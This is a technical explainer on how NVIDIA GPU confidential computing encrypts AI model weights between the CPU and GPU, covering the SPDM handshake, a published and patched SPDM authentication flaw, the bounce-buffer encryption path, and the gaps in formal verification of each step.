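# Unverified encryption between CPU and GPU in confidential computing

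## What GPU confidential computing protects between disk and GPU

Confidential computing runs software on a machine without letting the machine's owner see what the software is doing. The processor keeps the program and its data in an area, usually called a trusted execution environment (TEE), that the operating system and administrators cannot read. It can also sign a statement of which software is running there, so a remote user can check it before sending secrets. Intel and AMD CPUs had this feature years before graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. The first commercial version for GPUs came in July 2023, when NVIDIA opened early access on its H100.

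For AI companies, the main thing to protect is often the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) argues that weights can't be kept permanently offline like some other secrets, since they are useful only while they sit on servers that answer requests. It asks for GPUs with built-in cryptography so that weights can "remain encrypted until they are staged and loaded on the GPU", as a further layer of defence if somebody breaks into the host or the storage. The same post calls the technology nascent and warns that the CPU versions have had vulnerabilities. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* strongly recommends confidential computing, wherever it is available, for models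 whose theft would be dangerous enough to need the report's top two security levels.

On the H100 and its successors, weights travel from CPU to GPU as ciphertext. Nobody has published a machine-checked proof covering the code and circuits that encrypt them. Following one file is the easiest way to see what such a proof would have to cover.

### The path of a weight file

Suppose a company wants to run its model on a server that belongs to somebody else. The model has 70 billion parameters at one byte each, so the file is about 70 GB and just fits into the 80 GB of memory on an H100.

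The owner encrypts the weight file before sending it out. In the deployment that NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes, the model provider ships the encrypted weights with a hardened disk image, which the server operator launches. The operator can copy the weight file but can't use the copy without the key.

The image starts up as a confidential virtual machine (CVM). An ordinary virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others under a supervising program, the hypervisor, which can read all of its memory. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent this. The CPU gives each CVM its own temporary key, and an encryption engine in the memory controller encrypts the CVM's data as it goes to the memory chips and decrypts it as it returns. The CPU also blocks outside access to the CVM's memory pages. This process is invisible to software inside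 the CVM, which works on plaintext.

The CVM now needs the key to the weight file, and the owner will release the key only to a machine that has passed a check called attestation. The CPU and GPU each hash the firmware and settings they are running, then sign these hashes, called measurements, with keys that trace back to secrets inside the chip. A verifier compares the measurements with a list of known good values. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the signed document also includes a fresh public key. The owner's key server checks the document, encrypts the file key to that public key and sends it back, so the operator who relays the message can't read the file key.

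Meanwhile, the NVIDIA driver inside the CVM agrees on session keys with the GPU, probably before attestation. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), written for NVIDIA, describes that order and adds that successful attestation unlocks permission to run programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's computing platform. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) instrumented the driver to watch an H100 start up, and in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* they also place the key exchange early, before the GPU's resource-management firmware launches. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) instead reports that the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. The permission to run CUDA programs is a single "ready" bit. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025), either the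 attestation software or the user can set it, so a careless tenant can skip attestation.

The CVM uses the file key to decrypt the weights into its own memory. All 70 GB are then in plaintext to any software inside the CVM, and they have not yet reached the GPU.

The GPU cannot fetch them directly. It connects to the CPU over PCIe, the standard high-speed link for expansion cards. Devices on that link normally use direct memory access (DMA), which means they read and write the computer's main memory without the CPU copying the data. Unrestricted DMA would let a hostile device read all of a CVM's memory, so TDX and SEV-SNP let devices reach only the pages that the CVM has marked as shared. The host can read those pages too.

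The way around this is a bounce buffer, a stretch of shared memory that only ever holds ciphertext. The driver software in the CVM takes a piece of the weights, encrypts it under a session key and writes the result into the bounce buffer. The GPU's copy engine, the unit that moves data across the link, fetches the ciphertext by DMA, checks that nobody has altered it, decrypts it in hardware and writes the plaintext into GPU memory. Then comes the next piece, until the whole file is across. (The order of these steps matters a good deal for security, as does the question of which library does the encrypting.)

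The weights end up in the compute protected region, a part of GPU memory behind a hardware firewall that blocks the CPU and any neighbouring GPUs. The GPU's arithmetic units read the weights there at full speed. If a unit tries to write outside the region, the hardware raises a fault. The copy engine can move data out, but the hardware encrypts that data.

After the owner encrypts the file, the CVM decrypts each byte with the file key and encrypts it again with a session key, and the GPU then decrypts it. The encryption on disk and the encryption on the link are unrelated, and the CVM holds the data in plaintext between the two.

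The gap is a design choice. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which only the accelerator can get the file key, either by generating it or by receiving it from a key server after attesting itself. The host side would then need no TEE, because software on the CPU would only pass along ciphertext it could not read. NVIDIA's scheme follows the other pattern they describe, with one TEE on the CPU and one on the GPU, so it meets OpenAI's wish only loosely. The cloud operator never sees plaintext weights before they reach the GPU, but the guest operating system, the inference server and NVIDIA's drivers do. An attacker who breaks into the CVM can therefore read the weights without breaking the link. The link still matters because the weights cross it through memory that the host can read at will. Gu and colleagues point to earlier work in which researchers reconstructed deep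 learning models by snooping on unencrypted memory and PCIe traffic.

### AES-GCM in brief

The link is encrypted with AES-GCM, using a 256-bit key. The cipher takes the key *K*, a message *P*, and a nonce *N*, a 96-bit number that NVIDIA's documents call an initialization vector or IV. From *K* and *N* it generates a stream of random-looking bits *S*(*K*, *N*) and combines it with the message by exclusive-or, so the ciphertext is *C* = *P* ⊕ *S*(*K*, *N*). It then computes a short tag from the ciphertext and the key. The receiver has the same key, recomputes the tag, and rejects the message if the two tags differ. The nonce can be public, but it must never repeat under one key. If it does, both messages are encrypted with the same stream, and an eavesdropper can compute *C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂, which doesn't depend on the key. A repeat can also reveal the secret value used to compute the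 tags, which lets the attacker forge messages. In NVIDIA's scheme, as Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it, both ends count messages, and the receiver decrypts with the nonce from its own count and ignores any nonce that arrives with the data. If someone records an old message and sends it again, it therefore fails the tag check.

### Who the attacker is

NVIDIA's threat model extends the assumptions behind TDX and SEV-SNP to the GPU. The attacker may control the host operating system, the hypervisor, the boot firmware and every other device in the server. According to Gu and colleagues, such an attacker can watch and alter traffic on the link, flash the GPU's firmware, detach the card and attach it to a different CVM, or pull it out of the machine. The threats that Nertney and Mandakolathur count as in scope include software attacks, attempts to roll software back to an older version, replay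 of old data, attacks on the cryptography, and "basic" physical attacks. An example of a basic physical attack is the use of an interposer, a device that sits between a chip and its socket and records what passes.

The threat model explicitly excludes attacks on availability, because an operator can always cut the power or disconnect the GPU. It also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside. This second exclusion matters for the weights because the H100's high-bandwidth memory holds them unencrypted. In its early-access announcement for the H100, NVIDIA justifies leaving them unencrypted by saying that memory on the same package as the processor is secure against everyday physical attack tools. Gu and colleagues broadly agree, judging that such probing is technically hard and likely to destroy the chip. On the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell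 Server Edition, whose memory chips are outside the package, NVIDIA encrypts the traffic to those chips, according to its release notes.

Everything inside the boundary counts as trusted: the CPU and its firmware, the software in the CVM, and the GPU and its NVIDIA-signed firmware. The threat model does not cover bugs in any of these components.

### Modes on Hopper and Blackwell

The H100 and H200 belong to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 belong to the later Blackwell generation. Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink. NVLink is faster than PCIe and connects GPUs directly or through switch chips. The modes differ mostly in how they handle data sent over NVLink.

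| Mode | GPUs per CVM | PCIe, between CPU and GPU | NVLink, between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted, via bounce buffer | Not used |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8, with 4 switches | Encrypted, via bounce buffer | Plaintext |
| Blackwell, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted, via bounce buffer | Not used |
| Blackwell, multi-GPU | Up to 8 | Encrypted, via bounce buffer | Encrypted in hardware |

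In Protected PCIe mode, someone who tapped the NVLink wiring inside the server would read plaintext. Most of it would be intermediate results, since each GPU normally loads its own share of the weights over PCIe, but intermediate results can be sensitive too. Blackwell GPUs prevent this by encrypting NVLink traffic in hardware.

Blackwell's multi-GPU mode is recent, so documents from 2025 can be out of date. The August 2025 release notes limit each CVM to one GPU on Blackwell and describe the limit as temporary. Later, in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported running eight B200s with NVLink encryption on driver 590. NVIDIA's newer post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, which has benchmarks from driver 595, lists the mode for both the B200 and the B300. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers confidential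 containers (a way of running CVMs under the Kubernetes cluster manager), lists the B200 in single- and multi-GPU form but not the B300. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also advertises confidential computing on Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

Nertney and Mandakolathur mention that on Blackwell, given a suitable CPU, firmware and driver, the PCIe hardware can encrypt the link itself as an alternative to the bounce buffer. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid found that the driver on their B200 server with Intel TDX still sent bulk data through bounce buffers.

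CC-DevTools is a separate setting for developers who need to profile their code. It keeps the encrypted paths but turns the GPU's performance counters back on, and an attacker could use those counters to infer what the GPU is doing. The driver's ready bit is already set in this mode, so a tenant can detect the mode only through attestation, which fails for such a GPU.

### What a proof can establish

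Formal verification means stating precisely what a piece of code, a circuit or a protocol should do, then producing a proof that it does so, which a computer program checks step by step. Unlike testing, a proof can cover every possible input. A 256-bit key and a 96-bit nonce allow 2³⁵² combinations even before counting different messages, and a test suite can try only a tiny fraction of them. A proof of correctness rules out even an arithmetic error that affects one input in 2⁶⁴, which ordinary testing would almost certainly miss.

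Proofs about cryptography establish four rather different things, and people often run them together.

*Functional correctness* means that code computes the right answer. An AES-GCM program is functionally correct if, for every key, nonce and message of permitted length, it returns the ciphertext and tag that the published standard defines. The same definition applies to a circuit, such as the one in the copy engine.

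*Memory safety* means that code never reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use. The encrypting code in the CVM handles both plaintext weights and a buffer that the host can read, so a copy that runs past its bounds could put plaintext weights in that buffer.

*Secret-independent timing* means that neither the branches the code takes nor the memory addresses it accesses depend on secret data. The hypervisor shares a processor with the CVM and decides when the CVM runs, so it is well placed to measure timing differences that depend on secrets. Older AES software that uses lookup tables is the standard example of code that gives correct answers but leaks its key through the cache.

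*Security of a protocol model* concerns an exchange of messages, such as the one the driver and GPU use to agree on keys. Researchers describe the messages abstractly and prove that an attacker who can intercept, alter and replay them still cannot learn the secret or impersonate either side.

Each of these proofs covers only what its specification states. A correctness proof for AES-GCM treats the nonce as an input, so it still holds for a program that passes in the same nonce every time, which breaks the encryption. A timing proof assumes that only certain operations leak, but a processor may leak in other ways. A protocol proof assumes that both ends follow the protocol, so the firmware that reads the messages could still have a memory error. If a proof is about the source code, the compiler can still introduce a mistake.

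NVIDIA's white paper mentions formal verification once. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that immutability and formal verification "provide the foundation" for a root of trust, the component in the chip from which all later checks of identity and firmware start. They give neither a specification nor a result. The first version of the paper, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), contains nearly the same sentence. Whatever has been proved about it, the root of trust does its work when the GPU boots, before any weights cross the link.

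## How the driver and the GPU agree on keys

The driver and the GPU agree on the session keys that protect weights on the link through a handshake when the driver starts. The handshake follows the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard that lets the parts of a computer identify one another and set up an encrypted channel. SPDM is published by DMTF, an industry body whose members include AMD, Intel and NVIDIA. In SPDM, a requester starts the handshake and a responder answers. On an H100, the requester is part of NVIDIA's kernel driver, which runs inside the CVM, and the responder is part of the firmware on the GPU System Processor (GSP), a controller inside the GPU. NVIDIA publishes the driver's source code but keeps the firmware closed, so outsiders can read the code for only the requester's side of the handshake.

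### The handshake, message by message

NVIDIA's *SPDM Object Module*, a source file in the open driver with a copyright notice running to 2024, implements the requester's half. It calls libspdm, DMTF's open-source reference implementation of the standard, for most of the cryptography and restricts libspdm to a single configuration.

The handshake messages pass through memory that the host can read and change, as the weights do later, so the handshake has to be secure even if the host is the attacker.

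The driver starts the negotiation by requesting the protocol versions, optional features and algorithms that the GPU supports. SPDM allows many algorithms, but the driver offers only one for each purpose: ECDSA on the elliptic curve P-384 for signatures, SHA-384 for hashing, Diffie-Hellman on P-384 for key exchange, and AES-256-GCM for encryption. NVIDIA's build settings for libspdm also disable AES with 128-bit keys and key exchange on the smaller curve P-256. A common attack on such protocols is to alter the negotiation so that both sides agree on weak algorithms, and these settings leave the attacker few options. The driver then compares the result with what it expects and aborts if they differ.

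Next the driver fetches the GPU's certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device, and a chain of certificates leads back to a root that the checker already trusts. libspdm normally calls a function to check the chain at this point, but NVIDIA has replaced that function with a stub that always returns "true". According to a comment in the code, the attestation verifier checks the chain later.

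The key exchange comes next. *Formal Analysis of SPDM*, by Cremers, Dax and Naska, describes it step by step. The driver picks a random number *a* and sends *g*ᵃ, along with a 32-byte random value and half of a session number. Here *g* is a public starting point, and the operation is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The GPU picks its own random number *b* and replies with *g*ᵇ, along with another random value and the other half of the session number. Each side can now compute *g*ᵃᵇ, but someone who has seen only *g*ᵃ and *g*ᵇ cannot.

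On its own, this exchange would let the host substitute its own number for the GPU's. The GPU's reply therefore also includes a signature and an HMAC over the transcript, meaning the messages exchanged so far. The GPU makes the signature with the private key that belongs to its certificate. The HMAC is a checksum that only the holder of a key can compute, and its key is derived from *g*ᵃᵇ. If the host has changed an earlier message, the two sides have different transcripts and the checks fail. The driver answers with a FINISH message containing its own HMAC, and the GPU confirms with another HMAC.

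By default, only the responder proves its identity. SPDM lets the responder require the requester to do so too, and NVIDIA's build settings have an option for this, in which the driver uses a 3072-bit RSA key.

Both *a* and *b* are fresh for each session, so someone who later extracts the GPU's long-term signing key can't use it to decrypt recorded traffic. A large quantum computer could decrypt the traffic by recovering *a* from *g*ᵃ, and the host can record the handshake and the encrypted weights and wait for one. *libspdm* (Yao and Bellock, 2025), a presentation by an Intel and an NVIDIA engineer who work on the library, lists post-quantum cryptography as a feature of SPDM 1.4 and a goal for libspdm 4.0.

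At the end, both sides can derive what the code calls the export master secret. The driver copies it out of libspdm and wipes the library's copy, and a flag blocks any second read.

### Forty-four keys from one secret

The driver and the GPU each derive the same set of session keys from the master secret. Gu and colleagues recovered the complete list for an H100, which has 44 entries: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 (a security controller that checks signed commands and decrypts data), and 32 for the copy engines.

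| Engine | What the keys protect | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | The driver's commands and the GSP's answers, one key for each direction | 2 |
| GSP | Memory transfers between the CPU and the GSP, one key for each direction | 2 |
| GSP | Reports of memory faults, one key for faults the GPU can replay and one for the rest | 2 |
| SEC2 | Work submitted by applications and by the kernel, each with one key for encrypting and one for signing | 4 |
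| SEC2 | Commands to erase freed GPU memory, one key for encrypting and one for signing | 2 |
| Eight copy engines | Bulk data to and from the GPU, with separate keys for applications and for the kernel | 32 |

SEC2 can decrypt and verify but can't encrypt, so all six of its keys protect traffic going into the GPU. Each of the eight copy engines works in both directions and has four keys, one for user-mode software and one for kernel-mode software in each direction. These are "logical" engines, which schedule the work of the physical units that move the data.

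A model's weights normally reach the GPU through CUDA, whose driver library runs in user mode, so they should be encrypted with one of the eight user-mode keys for data going to the GPU. The kernel driver passes these keys to the closed-source CUDA library. Channels that use the same copy engine share its keys, so each channel has to count its own nonces carefully.

Splitting the keys this way limits the damage if one leaks. For example, a key for fault reports can't decrypt weights. But anyone who has the master secret can derive all 44 keys. This makes the kernel driver critical within the CVM, because it runs the handshake, briefly holds the master secret and distributes the derived keys.

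### Keys first, attestation afterwards

In *Why SPDM session must be established before GSP-RM boots*, a user on NVIDIA's developer forum asked why the driver sets up the SPDM session before the GPU's resource-management firmware boots. The reply was that almost everything depends on the session because the CPU encrypts every later boot command. Attestation follows once the boot is complete. Gu and colleagues give the same order in their overview of the GPU's engines, but their description of the boot sequence puts the key exchange after the firmware launches. Both versions place the key exchange before attestation, which contradicts Asad and Grunseid's account.

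After the GPU starts, a verifier program in the CVM collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the kernel driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy so that a compromised driver can't supply a false one. It checks the signatures in the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. Then it requests the signed report and checks its 64 measurement records against the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware version. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to the ready state.

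Because of the stub in the driver, the handshake accepts any certificate chain, including one the attacker made up, so this late check is more important than it looks. A program on the host that imitates an H100 can send a homemade certificate, sign the transcript with the matching private key and share a master secret with the driver without any step of the handshake failing. The verifier then catches the impostor, because the chain doesn't end at NVIDIA's root.

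That works only if the verifier examines the same certificate that signed the handshake. Otherwise the host could stand between the driver and a real H100, hold one session with each, and forward the real GPU's certificates and report when the verifier requests them. The driver's session object has a field for the attestation certificate chain, which the code erases with the rest of the session, so the verifier could get the right certificate from there. But NVIDIA added the link between the two checks outside the SPDM protocol, so a proof about SPDM alone won't cover it.

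If a tenant sets the ready bit by hand and skips attestation, the traffic is still encrypted, but the party at the other end could be the host.

The GPU's report doesn't show whether the driver that performed the handshake was modified. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports loading a modified kernel module and being surprised that verification still passed. The "driver" measurements probably cover the GPU firmware that ships with each driver release, so the CPU's attestation of the CVM would have to cover the kernel module itself.

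The driver allows one session at a time, and starting a new one requires resetting the GPU, seemingly because of this same order of events. If a handshake fails partway, the driver can simply start again. Once a handshake succeeds, the GPU's firmware boots with keys from that session, and those keys protect the driver's commands. Replacing all the keys would require booting the firmware again.

The reset also protects whoever used the GPU before. If a hostile host moved the GPU to a second CVM, and that CVM could negotiate new keys without a reset, it might find the first CVM's weights in memory. Gu and colleagues report that SEC2 can trigger a soft reset that deletes all session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before that memory becomes visible on the system bus.

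### What Tamarin found in SPDM

A proof that this handshake is safe would have to show that the protocol's design is secure, that the code for parsing and building messages is sound, and that the cryptographic primitives (the signature, hash, Diffie-Hellman arithmetic and cipher) compute the right answers. Researchers have worked on each of these problems separately, with different tools.

The protocol, SPDM, has had the most attention, nearly all of it from three researchers at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. When Cremers and colleagues began, the only public security analysis of SPDM was a three-page threat-model section in a DMTF white paper. SPDM borrows heavily from TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures web traffic. Many groups have formally analysed TLS 1.3, but their proofs don't carry over because SPDM handles its transcripts differently and allows more possible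 message sequences.

The analysis used Tamarin, a prover for security protocols. The user describes each step a party can take as a rule and states a property, such as "the attacker never learns this secret". Tamarin then looks for a proof or a counterexample. The attacker can read, drop and inject any message but can't break the cryptography. Tamarin doesn't limit the number of simultaneous sessions, so a proof covers cases that testers would never try.

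SPDM can set up a session in three ways. The parties can use certificates, as on the H100, public keys that a manufacturer installed in advance, or a secret key they already share (a pre-shared key, or PSK). The 2023 analysis covered SPDM 1.2.1, with one model for each mode and another for device attestation. For each key exchange, the researchers proved that the attacker doesn't learn the session secret and can't impersonate a party. They said the main gap was that no model allowed a device to support several modes at once.

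Cremers, Dax and Naska (2024), in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, closed that gap with a single model of all of SPDM 1.2. It has 71 rules, while the earlier models have 22 to 41 each. Using Tamarin, they found an attack on the PSK mode, although they had expected the combination to be secure and only the proof to be hard.

The attacker, who knows no keys, begins an ordinary certificate-mode session with a responder. The responder computes *g*ᵃᵇ, derives its handshake keys, stores them and replies. The attacker chose *a*, so it can derive the same keys. So far both sides have followed the protocol. The attacker then sends PSK_FINISH, the closing message of the PSK mode, instead of FINISH. The responder checks the HMAC with its stored key, which came from the certificate exchange. The check passes, so the responder accepts the attacker as a holder of the pre-shared key.

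In PSK mode, a correct HMAC proves who the requester is, because only the two partners have the pre-shared key, but in certificate mode it proves only that both sides saw the same messages. The responder stored the keys for both modes in the same place and did not record which mode it was in.

The researchers tried this on libspdm 2.3.1, released in January 2023. They changed the requester's code to call the wrong closing function, and the unmodified responder accepted the session. Versions back to 1.0.0 had the same flaw, as did a Rust implementation. DMTF registered the vulnerability with a critical severity score of 9.0 out of 10, and Yao and Bellock list it as DMTF-2023-0001. DMTF released a patch about two months after receiving the report and also changed the standard.

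The fix is for each side to record whether the session began with a pre-shared key and to reject a closing message from the other mode. With that change in the model, Cremers and colleagues proved secrecy of the handshake key and mutual authentication in all three modes, plus authentication of the responder and integrity of the measurements it reports. Work on the model took one person three to four months, and the main proofs run in under three hours on a computing cluster.

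A good model of the protocol could easily have missed the attack. Some other tools encourage the user to write a responder as a sequence in which PSK_FINISH can only follow the opening message of the PSK mode, which unintentionally excludes the attack. The SPDM 1.2 standard doesn't define a state machine (a list of the states a party can be in and the moves between them), so Cremers and colleagues built theirs from the conditions that the standard attaches to each message.

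### Whether the flaw reached NVIDIA

NVIDIA's driver uses the affected library. Yao and Bellock list the open kernel driver among the projects built on libspdm, and *机密计算* (2024), a Chinese-language blog post on the driver's code, shows a source folder named libspdm/2.3.1. The researchers demonstrated the attack on that same release. The folder name doesn't indicate whether NVIDIA had applied the patch to its copy.

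The exact protocol version is less clear. According to DMTF's *SPDM Releases libspdm 2.3 and 3.0* (2023), the 2.3 series conforms to SPDM 1.0.1, 1.1.2 and 1.2.1. NVIDIA's *SPDM Object Module* doesn't specify which of these to use, so the choice depends on what the GSP offers. SPDM 1.1 introduced encrypted sessions, so the version must be 1.1 or 1.2, and the flaw affected both.

The driver's source code permits one Diffie-Hellman session and sets the number of PSK sessions to zero, which is deliberate according to a code comment. The driver never opens the kind of session that the attack forges.

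The driver's lack of PSK support doesn't quite rule out the attack, because the flaw is in responders and the attacker would use its own requester. The attack requires the GSP's firmware to accept PSK_FINISH, and that firmware is closed-source. If NVIDIA left PSK mode out of the firmware, the attack would fail, and a device that only talks to a driver without PSK support has little reason to include that mode.

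Even a vulnerable GSP would probably not have exposed anyone's weights by this route. The attack gives the attacker its own session with a responder that treats it as more trusted than it is, but doesn't reveal the keys to anyone else's session. Protecting the weights depends on the check in the other direction, where the CVM verifies that it is talking to a real GPU, and the flaw doesn't affect that check.

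Cremers and colleagues also give a warning that may be more relevant to NVIDIA. SPDM lets vendors define their own messages and has few rules about what these may do, so a badly designed one can undo most of the guarantees. The header file rmspdmvendordef.h in the driver's SPDM code suggests that NVIDIA has such messages, which the general model can't cover.

### Proofs about the code that handles messages

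The mode-switch attack exploited a flaw in the standard, so even a program that followed SPDM 1.2.1 faithfully would have been vulnerable. Coding errors are a separate danger. SPDM messages have optional fields and fields whose length depends on other fields, and parsers for such formats have often had buffer overflows.

libspdm's core is C code, a language that doesn't prevent such errors. Yao and Bellock list what its developers do about this: unit tests, random inputs, static analysis, attack exercises by Intel and NVIDIA, and formal verification with CBMC, a tool that checks all executions of a C program up to a set length. They don't say which functions CBMC covers or which properties it checks. The library's second registered vulnerability, after the authentication bypass, was a case of undefined behaviour in C.

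NVIDIA has also funded a stronger approach, an SPDM responder with proofs about its code. *NVIDIA* (2023), a technical paper from AdaCore, which makes programming tools for safety-critical software, describes the joint project. Programmers specified the messages and the responder's behaviour in RecordFlux, a small language for describing binary formats and protocol sessions. Its tools turned about 3,000 lines of specification into 135,000 lines of SPARK, a subset of the Ada language limited to what a prover can analyse. NVIDIA already used SPARK for other firmware.

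The project covered a subset of SPDM 1.1.0. The team began with negotiation, key exchange and session termination, and later added the certificate and measurement messages and the key-update procedure. AdaCore names no messages from the PSK mode.

The SPARK prover established that no input can make the generated code read or write outside a buffer, overflow an integer or follow a null pointer. It also showed that the code never reads an optional message field that isn't there. AdaCore mentions proofs of "specific functional properties in several critical components" without listing them. The team relied on testing to check agreement with other implementations, running a complete key exchange against OpenSPDM, the project that became libspdm. The compiled responder took up less than 35 kB on a 64-bit RISC-V processor.

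These proofs don't establish that the handshake is secure. A responder could satisfy all of them and still accept the wrong closing message, because accepting it involves no memory error. RecordFlux does make programmers write out the session as explicit states and transitions, which the SPDM 1.2 standard did not do. Someone writing them out might well notice an unintended path into the PSK mode, but this doesn't prove that no such path exists.

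It isn't publicly known whether this code runs on the H100's GSP. AdaCore wrote in February 2023 that NVIDIA would integrate the library into the firmware of "microcontrollers and microprocessors that NVIDIA designs", and its paper never mentions the GSP. The code targets RISC-V, and Gu and colleagues identify the GSP as a RISC-V controller, but they say the same of SEC2 and of the processor that starts the GPU's boot. AdaCore has published a version of the source, so anybody can rerun the proofs, but only NVIDIA can show that the binary on a particular GPU was built from that source.

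The project also dealt only with the responder. Even if the GSP runs the SPARK code, the requester in the CVM is still libspdm and NVIDIA's own code around it, all written in C. The requester reads messages from memory that the host controls, so it needs a proof of memory safety just as much as the responder.

### The arithmetic underneath

Tamarin assumes the cryptographic primitives are perfect, and the SPARK proofs that AdaCore describes cover message structure and run-time errors, so neither would detect an arithmetic error in the P-384 code.

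libspdm leaves this arithmetic to another library, and comes with connections to two, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS. NVIDIA's build settings turn on libspdm's mode for FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules. Modules under that standard test themselves by running each algorithm on stored inputs and comparing the results with known answers, which catches a broken build or a faulty chip but covers only a handful of inputs.

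Replacing the handshake's CPU-side cryptography with verified code would require verified versions of P-384 key exchange and signatures, SHA-384, HMAC and AES-256-GCM. The list is short because the handshake uses a single fixed configuration. The GPU runs the same algorithms in firmware that only NVIDIA can change.

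## How weights cross the bounce buffer

After the handshake, the CVM and the GPU hold the same session keys, and the inference program can copy the weights to the GPU with the ordinary CUDA function cudaMemcpy or one of its variants. The program's code is the same whether or not confidential computing is on, because everything that protects the weights on the link happens beneath that call.

### One copy from start to finish

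The CUDA user-mode driver is NVIDIA's closed library inside the CVM. When a program starts to use the GPU, before the first copy, this driver gets the keys from the kernel driver through a call named GetKMB. Gu and colleagues found that the two drivers then interact little until the program cleans up, so the kernel driver takes almost no part in the copies.

When the program calls cudaMemcpy on part of the weight file, the library cuts the data into pieces and encrypts each one, whereas without confidential computing the copy engine could read the data straight from the program's memory. Asad and Grunseid measured the size of these pieces by putting a probe on the encryption library in a CVM with a B200. While 8.25 GiB came back from the GPU, they counted 17,505 decryption calls averaging 517 KB, which matches the size of the bounce buffer. If the pieces are as large on the way in, a 70 GB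 weight file needs about 135,000 encryption calls.

For each piece, the CUDA library supplies the copy engine's key and the next nonce, and a CPU core encrypts the piece in software. The ciphertext and tag go into the bounce buffer.

Accounts differ on how the ciphertext reaches the bounce buffer. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog) lists encryption and the copy into the bounce buffer as separate steps. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the encryption function writes its output directly into shared memory. Tan and colleagues are probably right, since they intercepted calls to that function and had to supply the output themselves.

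A correctness proof for an encryption function normally assumes that nothing else changes the output while the function runs, but the bounce buffer is in shared memory, which the host can change at any time. If the function read its ciphertext back from the bounce buffer to compute the tag, the host could alter the ciphertext before that read. The tag would then match the altered ciphertext, and the GPU would accept it.

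Sources also disagree, on a smaller point, about which software manages the buffer. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) gives SWIOTLB, the Linux kernel's general-purpose bounce buffer, as the example. Asad and Grunseid traced SWIOTLB and saw it carry only disk and network traffic. The GPU's traffic went through buffers that NVIDIA's driver manages.

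Finally, the copy engine fetches the piece, checks it and decrypts it into GPU memory.

Data returning from the GPU takes the same route in reverse. The copy engine encrypts it, and the CPU checks and decrypts it in software. The model's output always travels this way, but weights rarely do unless the program is swapping parts of the model out of GPU memory. Decrypting on the CPU is riskier than encrypting because the input comes from memory that the host can rewrite, so the decryption code must reject a piece with a bad tag before the program uses any of it.

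### The evidence for OpenSSL

The CUDA library is closed-source, but it encrypts data by calling OpenSSL, a widely used open-source cryptography library. Several groups have established this independently.

Tan and colleagues found that CUDA calls the OpenSSL function EVP_EncryptUpdate. They replaced it with a version that skipped the encryption and copied in ciphertext they had prepared earlier, and the H100 accepted the ciphertext. This would have failed if CUDA had been doing the real encryption somewhere else.

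Building on that result, Gu and colleagues wrote a small CUDA program, loaded a modified copy of OpenSSL ahead of the normal one, and recorded every cryptographic call the driver made. The keys in those calls matched the session keys that the kernel driver had derived from the SPDM secret, which ties the OpenSSL calls to the CPU-GPU link.

Both of those studies used the H100. Asad and Grunseid's probe extends the finding to Blackwell and driver 595, and also shows that the calls reach OpenSSL through an NVIDIA component that implements PKCS#11, a standard interface to cryptographic modules.

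Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested whether the link's speed depends on OpenSSL. Modern CPUs have special instructions for AES and for the multiplication used to compute the GCM tag. When Yin and Wang stopped the CVM's OpenSSL from using them, the bandwidth of simultaneous copies in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s.

In its *Secure AI Operations Guide*, NVIDIA (2025) tells customers to use OpenSSL 3.5.0 or newer because those versions encrypt faster with AVX-512, a set of CPU instructions that process 512 bits at a time. NVIDIA adds that designs based on bounce buffers benefit most. The advice implies that the customer chooses the OpenSSL version, which matters for anyone hoping to put verified code there.

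### Which parts outsiders can inspect

| Step | What does it | Source code | Published machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request the copy | The application, such as the inference server vLLM | Open for vLLM | None |
| Hand over the copy engine's key | NVIDIA's kernel driver | Open | None |
| Make the buffer's pages readable by the host | Linux kernel in the CVM | Open | None |
| Choose the key, nonce and buffer for each piece | CUDA user-mode driver | Closed | None |
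| Encrypt and compute the tag | OpenSSL | Open | None for OpenSSL as released, though other libraries have verified AES-GCM |
| Fetch, check and decrypt | Copy engine | Closed hardware design | None |

The closed-source CUDA user-mode driver sits between two open components and decides which nonces and memory addresses OpenSSL gets. A proof about OpenSSL's code wouldn't cover those choices. Gu and colleagues could see the driver's outgoing calls but not the logic that produced them, and they call part of their account of CUDA "reasoned speculation". They examined six data paths between the CVM and the GPU and rated only CUDA's as unknown for both confidentiality and integrity.

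### Hardware encryption at one end only

Red Hat describes the link differently in *Protect data offloaded to GPU-accelerated environments with OpenShift sandboxed containers* (2026), which says that AES-256-GCM hardware encrypts and decrypts transfers between CPU and GPU "at PCIe line rate". If so, encryption would not slow transfers, and there would be no software cipher to verify.

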